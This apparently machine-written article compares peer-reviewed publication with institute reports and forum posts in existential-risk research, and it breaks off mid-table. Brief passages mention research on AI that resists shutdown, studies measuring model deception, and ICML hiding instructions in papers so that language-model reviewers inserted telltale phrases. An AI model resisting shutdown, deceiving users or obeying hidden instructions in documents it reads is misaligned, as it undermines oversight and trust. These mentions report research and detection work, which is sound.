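# Peer-reviewed publication versus reports and forum posts in existential-risk research

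## The publishing routes and who uses them

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. These include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced AI, which a large share of people in the field now work on. The definition also covers disasters that people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Wordings vary slightly between institutes. On their *About us* page, staff at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) say they aim to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which would also cover a collapse that humanity later recovers from.

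Existential-risk researchers come from philosophy, computer science, economics, biology and other subjects. University centres write largely for academic journals and presses, while independent organisations, most of which work on AI, mostly issue preprints, technical reports and online posts. The publishing route determines who checks a piece of work before readers see it and affects which readers take it seriously.

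### Forms of publication

The publishing routes differ most in who can stop a piece from appearing. A journal editor can reject a manuscript at once (a desk rejection) or send it for peer review, in which specialists, usually anonymous, advise the editor whether to accept it, reject it or require changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his best-known argument for making existential risk a global priority in the peer-reviewed journal *Global Policy* in 2013.

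Machine learning researchers publish more at conferences than in journals. At large conferences such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors submit full papers by a fixed deadline, other researchers review them, and the programme chairs decide which to publish in the proceedings. These conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings whose organisers choose the papers, usually after a lighter review. A paper described as "at ICML" may therefore have been accepted by either the main conference or a workshop.

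The institute that issues a working paper or technical report decides whether to publish it. A working paper is a paper in academic form that an institute puts out in its own series, usually before it goes to a journal. A technical report is a finished study that an organisation issues after whatever checking it chooses to do. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) issued its 2008 roadmap on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain in software) as a technical report, and in 2015 two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, proposed a refined definition of existential risk in another institute report. Librarians file reports and working papers as grey literature, the term for documents issued outside journals and academic presses. Labels for how a report was reviewed can be vague. In Oxford's online repository, the entry for FHI's final report (2024) lists the institute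 as publisher and the peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", which does not identify the reviewers.

A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly before or without peer review. On arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science and physics, moderators check that a submission looks like scholarly work in the right subject, but do not judge whether it is correct. Anyone with an account can post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew up around the study of rationality, or on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Readers then comment and vote. The Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong for research on making AI systems act as people intend, is harder to enter. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, an author must first win "significant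 trust" from existing members, mainly by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in the field is not enough.

The same work can take several of these forms in turn. A paper may go up as a preprint in spring, appear at a conference in winter and reach a journal two years later, and readers may cite any version.

### University centres and independent organisations

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, with three years of funding, to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on large questions about humanity's prospects. At its peak it employed around 40 people. Sandberg, who worked there as a researcher, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April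 2024. Sandberg blames slow and rigid administration, along with the institute's own neglect of university politics. The Faculty did not make its reasons public, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous noted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, so it is unclear whether the institute's choice of topics or its publishing habits played any part.

Oxford's other centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Its staff in philosophy, economics and psychology set out to get other academics working on the same questions. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its website is now an archive of its papers.

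The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is still active. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012, its first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015, and in 2026 Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity still lists it as one of its three research centres. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, is also active. Its staff planned the *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) for about 250 people in June.

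The oldest of the independent organizations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a quarter of a century ago as the Singularity Institute. METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and tests what the newest AI models can do. Redwood Research does technical work on AI safety, and Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, such as the computing power used for training. All four were still operating in 2026.

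FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021. According to Sandberg, it left to escape restrictions that the Faculty's administration had imposed. The team became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which describes 2025 as its most productive research year yet in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### What careers and funders reward

A university researcher's next job usually depends on a committee drawn from an established discipline. Most of its members will not know the candidate's specialty, so they use a journal's name as a quick, if crude, signal of quality. Promotion panels and grant reviewers do the same. National research assessment also pushes departments towards journals. In the UK, the Research Excellence Framework grades a selection of each department's work every few years, and public funding follows the grades. Its rules admit reports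 and working papers, but departments mostly submit journal articles and books.

Sandberg gives the fullest account of how these general features of academic life played out in an existential-risk centre, though it is one insider's recollection and he warns that it is not unbiased. In FHI's early years, when it had three salaried researchers besides its director, members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, so the institute needed candidates whose work those members could follow. It found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

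From November 2005 to July 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) counted 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. That is about two journal papers a month from a very small staff, although Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this research may have served grants more than the institute's own purposes. FHI also hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. The rest had to look elsewhere, so anyone who hoped to stay in academia had good reason to publish in journals while at FHI.

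Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg writes that this unrestricted money let the institute expand in the directions its members thought would matter most. The institute still had to follow the Faculty of Philosophy's hiring rules, and a large part of the second grant went unspent.

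The same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder on the independent side. By Transformer's count, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities, individuals and others working on the arrival of transformative AI. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Such funders rarely require journal articles. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from grantees who openly publish outside journals and keep their funding.

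MIRI is the extreme case. In 2018 its leaders decided not to publish new results by default, and MIRI announced this in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described this "nondisclosure-by-default policy" as covering its research overall, and also reported on hiring and fundraising. A young philosopher on a two-year university contract could hardly have withheld results by default and expected another post. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI sought donors who would let it try odd projects without exhaustively justifying each one. The appeal gave governance work and a popular book as examples of what donations had recently paid for, whereas earlier donations had paid for research publications.

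If funders do not ask for papers, researchers decide whether to write them, and many see little reason to. In 2023, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, listed on LessWrong the reasons AI-safety researchers outside academia tend to give him for not publishing: they already work with the people they want to talk to, they do not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are busy and nobody wants the job. None of these is a complaint about peer review itself, and the second suggests that some of the gap is due to a lack of training.

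The pressure to publish in peer-reviewed venues is also weaker in machine learning than in philosophy, even inside universities. Adam Gleave, founder of the AI-safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Computer scientists can build a reputation on preprints in a way that philosophers cannot, so academics studying the same risk may get quite different advice about where to publish.

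### Traffic between the routes

The publication list of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shows how far a university centre could depend on its own series. The heading that covers existential risk in philosophy, ethics and future generations, has 40 entries: 19 journal articles, 11 working papers, 7 chapters in edited books and 3 technical reports. Three of the chapters appeared in a book that GPI researchers edited. One of the working papers dates from 2019, so the usual description of a working paper as a step towards a journal does not always hold.

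Individual researchers also used more than one form of publication. GPI's Thornley worked on how to design an AI that does not resist being switched off. On this problem, the archive lists his article in *Philosophical Studies*, a paper with four co-authors at a technical AI-safety conference, and two working papers.

Cambridge's CSER reports to forum readers as well as academics. Its staff posted the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* (2018) on the EA Forum, and the first achievement they listed was the publication of twelve papers. LessWrong, another forum, has university roots. It grew partly out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Oxford's FHI helped start in November 2006.

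Independents turn to academic venues when they want a specialist audience. FHI, which was based in a university, had done so earlier. Its members began publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science. *Announcing* (June 2026) lists six new papers by MIRI's Technical Governance Team for an ICML workshop on technical AI governance. MIRI promoted the workshop, then in its second year, by pointing to ICML's standing in the field. Workshop papers carry less weight than papers in the main proceedings. The team still publishes its shorter pieces directly on the *MIRI TGT Blog*.

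### The Singularity Institute's argument over journals

MIRI's supporters argued the question out in 2011, when it was still the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left an IT job to write about machine ethics, posted a case for journals on LessWrong. The institute had existed for about ten years without an article in an established peer-reviewed journal. Having read most of the machine-ethics literature, he thought that the field had not caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in 2001, and that one cause was the institute's failure to present its ideas in the field's own language. He gave five reasons for changing course:

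- Many donors know the difference between conference papers and journal articles, and would think the institute more valuable and credible.
- Its views would look less like those of a cult.
- Short, well-cited replies to common questions would save its people from answering them over and over.
- Writing in the language of the mainstream would help capable outsiders make progress on "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI with goals that are safe for humanity.
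- Publication would invite criticism, and some of it would be right.

He was frank about the work involved. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had introduced the term "volition" for what a person would choose if they knew the facts, although philosophers already had a large literature on "informed desires". A journal would have expected Yudkowsky to use the existing vocabulary and cite that literature, or to argue for a new term.

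Soon afterward Muehlhauser posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI being the Singularity Institute). He wrote that articles on websites, including Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more attention and more good effect than their journal counterparts. He argued that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to get past reviewers' biases and aversion to novelty. He also thought it was easier to collaborate with established academics who had already cleared those hurdles, as the institute's associate Carl Shulman was doing.

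Several readers were unconvinced. One observed that Bostrom's preprints had presumably gone on to be published, so the first reason supports posting papers online but is no argument against also sending them to a journal. Another defended review, saying that criticism and resubmission usually produce a better paper and that publication gives non-specialists a fair idea of how much weight to put on it. A third wondered whether FHI might write for journals while the Singularity Institute did not. That is roughly what happened, with the exceptions already described.

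In June 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, wrote on LessWrong that he no longer agreed with either post. He now thought that research on Friendly AI happened in conversations, mailing lists and forum threads, and that researchers were not waiting for papers to move it forward. He wanted papers because they reached busy people who use peer review to decide what to read, showed outsiders that the institute could do serious research, and made its writers state their ideas clearly and connect them to existing work. He did not think to include producing original research among these purposes. Publication delays hardly troubled him, because the institute posted most of its peer-reviewed papers as preprints when it wrote them. Since nobody's career there depended on a particular journal, he was prepared to drop any that wanted thirty hours of revisions the institute did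 not think improved the paper.

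## How journal and conference review works, and how reliably it sorts papers

Muehlhauser wanted the Singularity Institute to publish papers partly because busy people use peer review to decide what to read. How sensible that is depends on how well editors and reviewers can judge a manuscript in the time they spend on it. Nobody appears to have measured this for papers on existential risk, so the evidence comes from medicine, economics and machine learning. The machine-learning results apply most directly, because technical AI safety work is reviewed at the same conferences.

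### A manuscript's path through a journal

An author sends a manuscript to one journal at a time, since journals generally forbid simultaneous submission. An editor, usually an academic who does the job alongside research, decides whether the paper fits the journal and has a reasonable chance of acceptance. If not, the author gets a desk rejection, often with only a sentence or two of explanation. No specialist has read the paper by then, so a manuscript on an unusual subject depends heavily on what one editor thinks belongs in the field.

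If the paper passes the editor's initial screening, the editor looks for reviewers. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, put the usual number at one to three. Editors invite people whose expertise overlaps with the paper and, if they decline, keep asking until somebody agrees. Because reviewers are unpaid, Heesen and Bright, both philosophers, suspect that the job can go to whoever finds it hardest to refuse. Reviewers are harder to find for a paper that spans several subjects. For example, an ethics journal editor who receives a manuscript on engineered pandemics and future generations will know plenty of ethicists but perhaps no virologists.

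Each reviewer sends the editor a report with objections and a recommendation. Editors rarely accept a first version unchanged, and the best an author can realistically expect is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit. The author rewrites the paper and returns it with a letter answering every objection, and the editor often sends both back to the same reviewers. An author whose paper is rejected can submit it to another journal, where the new reviewers normally have not seen the first reports.

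Reviewers mostly read the manuscript and do not usually rerun experiments or collect data. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of trials at biomedical journals, includes one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) in which reviewers spent an average of a little under two hours per manuscript, whether or not they had received training.

### How machine-learning conferences differ

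NeurIPS 2021 is a well-documented example because its chairs described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). All 9,122 submissions followed the same timetable, in which submissions closed on 28 May, authors saw their first reviews on 3 August, and decisions went out on 28 September. In place of a single editor, the conference had a hierarchy of more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs who ran the discussions and recommended decisions, 95 senior area chairs who compared decisions across areas, and four programme chairs at the top. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews, as many as a journal editor would normally seek.

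Journals and conferences differ mainly in how much revision they allow. A journal editor can give an author a year to revise a paper, but a conference committee has to decide within weeks, largely on the paper as submitted. NeurIPS authors had one week to respond to their reviews, followed by some further discussion with the committee. An author whose paper needs six more months of work has to accept a rejection and submit to a later conference.

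Conferences also draw their reviewers from their authors. ICML requires submitting authors to review other submissions, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, writes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing across academia. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 scored each paper from 1 to 10 and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Only those who chose 5 declared that they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and a reviewer could choose 3, "fairly confident", without having done so.

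### Evidence that reviewers can tell papers apart

The best evidence in favour of journal review comes from economics. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched anonymised submissions at four leading journals to the citations the papers later received. Reviewers' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed the recommendations closely. Their model allowed for the fact that a journal's prestige can itself attract citations.

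Card and DellaVigna also found that papers by prolific authors later collected more citations than other papers that reviewers had rated equally. Either reviewers hold well-known authors to a higher standard, or other researchers cite those authors more than their work deserves. In the 2017 working-paper version, *What do Editors Maximize?*, they asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and say how many citations each should have relative to the other. The answers gave no sign that prolific authors were over-cited, so Card and DellaVigna concluded that reviewers and editors were giving less prolific authors some help. If editors elsewhere do the same, an unknown researcher with an existential-risk paper has a reason to choose a journal.

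A second large study concerns grant applications, which reviewers judge before the work is done. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better review scores had better results, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' publication records and institutions. According to the abstract, reproduced in a beSpacific blog post of the same title, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

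Li and Agha's finding is an average over a huge sample, and individual grants varied a great deal. "There's a lot of scatter at every score," Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, told Science News in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*. An earlier analysis of 1,492 grants at a different NIH institute found no correlation between scores and later publications or citations. Another group reanalysed 102,740 of the grants in Li and Agha's data and concluded that the NIH's system was flawed, Lab Manager reported. One difficulty is that all these studies cover only funded grants. Reviewers had already removed the weakest proposals, and the remaining ones are harder to rank.

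The same thing seems to happen with conference papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, went back to its papers seven years later. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, standard error 0.05), and a weak correlation of 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Even so, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

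All of these studies measure quality by citations, but authors may cite a paper because they built on it, because it is the standard reference, or because they think it is wrong. Reviewers and citing authors also belong to the same discipline and share its tastes, so a strong correlation between reviewers' judgments and citations may show only that reviewers can predict what their colleagues will like. This is a particular problem for existential-risk research. If a discipline has little interest in human extinction, a correct paper on it could collect far fewer citations than a mistaken paper that everyone disputes.

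There is less evidence on correctness, and it is less favourable. Heesen and Bright cite work showing that articles in high-ranking journals overstate effect sizes more and are retracted more often than articles in lower-ranking ones. Retractions are ambiguous evidence, though, because prominent articles get more scrutiny, so readers may be more likely to find their errors.

Leek, Taub and Pineda (2011), in *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, studied an online game that imitated peer review and in which the experimenters knew the right answers. Players cooperated 13% more when reviewers' behaviour was public than when it was hidden, and those who cooperated had an 11% higher rate of accurate reviewing. The result favours cooperation between authors and reviewers, but players who cooperated may simply have been more careful. It also does not show how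 much accuracy review adds over having no review.

### Errors that reviewers miss

A more direct test is to put errors into a manuscript and count how many of them reviewers notice. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, describes how Schroter and colleagues did this with reviewers for the BMJ in 2008. They took three papers that had already passed review and inserted nine major and five minor errors. They approached more than 600 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper. On average, a reviewer found about three of the nine major errors or slightly fewer. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the figure as 2.6.

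An editor has more than one report, so a journal should catch more errors than a single reviewer does. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching any given error (2.6 out of 9) and three reviewers work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.71³, or about 36%. Together they would catch about six of the nine errors. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. On the other hand, the experiment could understate what reviewers would notice if an editor asked for a complete list, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may see no reason to list the rest.

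Reviewers also miss problems in genuine manuscripts. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers of a set of randomised trials identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback made no difference to the quality of reviewers' reports. However, the trials varied a lot, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a modest benefit.

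Reviewers are poorly placed to detect fraud. Heesen and Bright quote a criminologist who observed that "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

Testing reviewers by planting errors is fairly easy with medical trials, because reviewers have checklists for them and can agree on what counts as a mistake. Nobody seems to have tried it with a philosophy paper or a report on AI risk. The experiment would be hard to design, because a bad premise is harder to define than a missing control group.

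### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested whether its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

Beygelzimer and her fellow chairs repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. This time the reviewers did not know about the duplication, though the authors did because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%.

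Because few papers get in, a disagreement rate of 23% means that one committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Call the acceptance rate *a* and the disagreement rate *d*. In every disagreement, one committee accepts the paper and the other rejects it, so on average the papers that a given committee accepts and the other rejects make up *d*/2 of all submissions. Each committee accepts a share *a* of submissions, so the chance that the other would have rejected one of its accepted papers is *d*/(2*a*). For 2021 this is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or about 51%.

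If both committees had drawn lots, the chance would have been 1 − *a*, since the second committee would reject any paper, good or bad, at its usual rate. The same arithmetic works for both years:

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Average acceptance rate (*a*) | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Committees disagreed (*d*) | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted by one, rejected by the other: *d*/(2*a*) | 49% | 51% |
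| The same figure if committees drew lots: 1 − *a* | 74% | 77% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, compared with roughly three-quarters if acceptance were random. Review therefore gets only about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted fewer than 45 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would plausibly accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers the first accepted.

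Rejections were more consistent, as one would expect when committees reject most papers. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. The top honours were the least consistent. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A spotlight label therefore adds little information beyond the paper's acceptance.

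Some of this disagreement is harmless. The 2021 chairs asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what had happened and received feedback on 99. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. For some papers, though, one committee had missed a serious problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

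Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score was personal opinion by splitting it into the judgement shared by reviewers of the same paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper. After they removed general generosity, shared judgement and individual opinion accounted for about equal parts of the variation. In a simulation built on these figures, a second committee with three reviewers per paper accepted about 62% of the papers the first had accepted. Adding reviewers raised agreement, but by less each time.

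They also warned against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but judge the papers badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, some variety in those mistakes may be useful, because one committee might accept a type of paper that another dislikes. This matters for existential-risk research, a small field whose subject some reviewers find odd.

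The 2021 experiment may have made the committees look less consistent than they were, because some authors put most of their effort into answering the more favourable set of reviews. In 50 cases, they commented only on the copy with the higher score.

Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 came out in other venues, including 72 at one conference whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. Authors are not much better than committees at judging their papers. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* describes a survey in which NeurIPS 2021 authors ranked their own submissions. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another was rejected, the author's ranking contradicted the committee's decision 34% of the time. For someone reading about AI safety, a NeurIPS acceptance is therefore modest evidence in a paper's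 favour, and the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, because the paper may have drawn an unfavourable committee or never been submitted.

### The case for abolishing pre-publication review

Heesen and Bright think that these weaknesses, together with the time review takes, justify ending it in its present form. Under their proposal, authors could publish a paper on an open archive similar to arXiv as soon as they think it is ready. Other researchers could comment, and authors could post new versions. Journals would become curated collections of articles already on the archive, and their editors would organise reviews after publication. They point out that parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this.

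They judge the change only by how efficiently scientists produce knowledge. They expect clear benefits from faster sharing, from letting researchers choose what to review, and from lower costs to libraries. (They cite estimates of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article and $10 to maintain a paper on arXiv.) Hiring committees could also give more weight to "long-run credit", meaning what a whole field makes of a paper over the years, and less to the verdict of an editor and a few reviewers.

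Heesen and Bright then argue that little of value would be lost. Journals are so numerous, and their standards vary so much, that almost anything can pass review somewhere. Readers therefore learn little from acceptance alone, and review can help them sort papers only if the more prestigious journals publish better work. Heesen and Bright find no good evidence that they do. They also note that reviewers of the same manuscript tend to disagree, and that at one leading medical journal reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

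Heesen and Bright worry more about two other possible effects of abolishing pre-publication peer review. Outsiders such as journalists and officials use peer review as a guarantee, and nobody knows what would replace it. Famous authors might also attract even more of the attention if a prestigious journal could no longer draw readers to an unknown author. They count both issues as neutral because evidence is lacking, and conclude that abolition is better in some respects and worse in none. That conclusion depends heavily on counting both as neutral, but a reader who thinks the guarantee probably does some good has no reason to score it as zero just because nobody has measured it.

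Darrell Rowbottom replied in the same journal with *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022). He argues that Heesen and Bright leave out the cost of changing systems, some ways review before publication may prevent bias, and the burden of the many extra papers that authors would publish. The last objection is stronger now that authors can use language models to produce papers far more quickly.

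The dispute is now over whether a crowd of readers would judge papers better than a few chosen reviewers. Arvan, Bright and Heesen argue in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* that it would, using a result about majority voting. If judges decide independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right about 65% of the time, and among 25 judges about 85%.

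The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time about some kind of paper, a majority vote of 25 judges is right about 15% of the time. *Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller 2025) raises a similar objection. In its model, established researchers favour work that agrees with their own, and the chance that a truly revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the crowd grows. For existential-risk work, the main question is therefore whether a large group of readers would be biased, and in which direction. Readers on an AI-risk forum and readers in a philosophy department could well be biased in opposite directions.

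In *A Defense of Peer Review*, Elton accepts that junk science reaches top journals but argues for strengthening review instead of replacing it.

### Submission numbers and AI-written reviews

The 2014 and 2021 experiments took place before reviewers had capable language models and before the latest surge in submissions. Verma reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number. Its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members. Growth does not necessarily make decisions more arbitrary. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, and the 2021 chairs found no increase in inconsistency. But organisers who need thousands of new reviewers in one year probably have to accept less experienced ones.

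Many reviewers now turn to AI. In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that some reviews of his papers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were oddly long-winded and asked for unusual statistical analyses. He offered a reward on social media to anyone who could scan the conference's submissions, and Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, took up the offer. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, Pangram screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. It classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half of them.

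These figures depend on the detector. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* cautions that such classifiers are imperfect and seem to have missed some reviews that clearly came from a language model. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the problem. ICLR noted on its blog that its rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

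*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment that ICML ran in 2026, when the conference had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer.

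The experiment compared two rules that many reviewers broke, so it does not show that AI-written reviews are as good as human ones. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, so the share of all reviewers who broke the rules could be higher or lower.

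ICML's organisers also hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model put telltale phrases in its review. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical post about the episode, says that this method flagged about 800 reviews, that organisers checked each one by hand, and that they rejected about 500 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. These papers were rejected because of how their authors had reviewed other people's work, regardless of the papers' own merits.

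### What acceptance certifies for a speculative argument

When an experiment passes review, a reader can infer that a few specialists found the design sensible and the analysis free of obvious mistakes. The planted-error studies suggest that this is a weak assurance, but other researchers can repeat the experiment and have some chance of finding out if the result was wrong. Much AI safety research consists of such experiments. For example, a reviewer of a study that measures how often a model deceives its users can ask how the researchers chose the tests and whether the sample was large enough.

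A reviewer can also, in principle, check a mathematical result by following each step of its proof. Reviewers may not do so, and the NeurIPS confidence scale allows for that.

Much of the best-known work on existential risk concerns events that have never happened. A reviewer of an argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, that the author has answered the standard objections, and that the paper cites the relevant literature, but has no record of past cases to check the premises against. Nor can anyone later repeat the event to see whether the reviewer was right. Bostrom's 2013 article in *Global Policy* passed peer review, so a reader can reasonably infer that an editor, advised by specialists, found the argument worth publishing in a policy journal. The acceptance does not establish that reducing existential risk should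 be a global priority, and a reader can learn almost nothing from it about how likely extinction is.

According to Heesen and Bright, review guarantees an outsider only that at least one fairly disinterested expert thought the manuscript deserved an audience. Reviewers can usually offer more than this for an experiment. They can also judge the logic and scholarship of a speculative argument, but two careful reviewers may still disagree about whether its assumptions are plausible.

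## How reports and forum posts are checked without a journal

Reports that institutes publish themselves and articles posted on forums lack even the modest assurance that journal review gives. Other people usually read such work critically, but either the author or a funder chooses them, or they are whoever happens to see it.

### Comments on a draft

The most common check, and the hardest for an outsider to see, is asking people to comment on a draft. The author shares it online with colleagues and perhaps a few outside experts, who leave comments in the margins. The author then makes whatever changes seem worthwhile and publishes, though some organisations require a manager's approval first. The finished report thanks the commenters by name.

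The acknowledgements list who saw a draft, but not what they thought of it. Someone who rejected the main argument appears in the same list as someone who corrected two dates. Authors tend to ask people who know the subject and will answer quickly, which in a small field often means friends and former colleagues. These people may understand a paper on AI risk better than the reviewers a journal editor could find, but they are less likely to question an assumption they all share.

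Academics also circulate drafts and present their work at conferences before submitting it to a journal, as the philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in a 2023 blog post, so they get informal comments as well as peer review. Some independent organisations may get little feedback of either kind. Thorstad quotes critics of Conjecture, an AI-safety company, who judged most of its public research to be below the standard of a workshop paper and advised it to set up an internal review process. Conjecture called their document a hit piece and, by his account, refused to discuss the substance in detail.

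### Commissioned review

A funder, or the organisation that wrote a report, can also pay experts to assess it. The client chooses the experts, usually sends them a list of questions, and may publish their written answers with or without their names. The author can revise the report or reply. There is no editor, and the client alone decides how to act on the reviews.

Open Philanthropy ran an unusually thorough review of this kind in 2016, when deciding whether to fund MIRI. In its account of the grant, it explains that MIRI's work often fits no academic subfield, so few people clearly have the background to judge it. Most of the work belonged to a programme called Agent Foundations, which sought a mathematical account of how a highly reliable reasoner should think, as groundwork for safe advanced AI. MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four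 were written up, but the fifth, on "logical induction", was still unwritten and confidential, so only a programme officer and one adviser assessed it.

Twelve people reviewed the four papers. Eight were outsiders (seven computer science professors and a graduate student), and four were the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The outsiders were asked whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited means of deduction. The advisers considered how far the results advanced MIRI's programme and whether more work like this would reduce the risk from AI. One programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme, roughly fifty times as long as a reviewer for the *British Medical Journal* spends on a manuscript.

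Before sending the papers out, the foundation asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict the reviews. For each paper, he estimated the probability that the outside reviewers would find it bad, middling ("meh") or good. Soares published the forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), and the foundation released most of the reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

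| Paper | Status in 2016 | Forecast: bad / middling / good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection for HOL | Conference proceedings, 2015 | 25% / 65% / 10% | One outside reviewer, very favourable |
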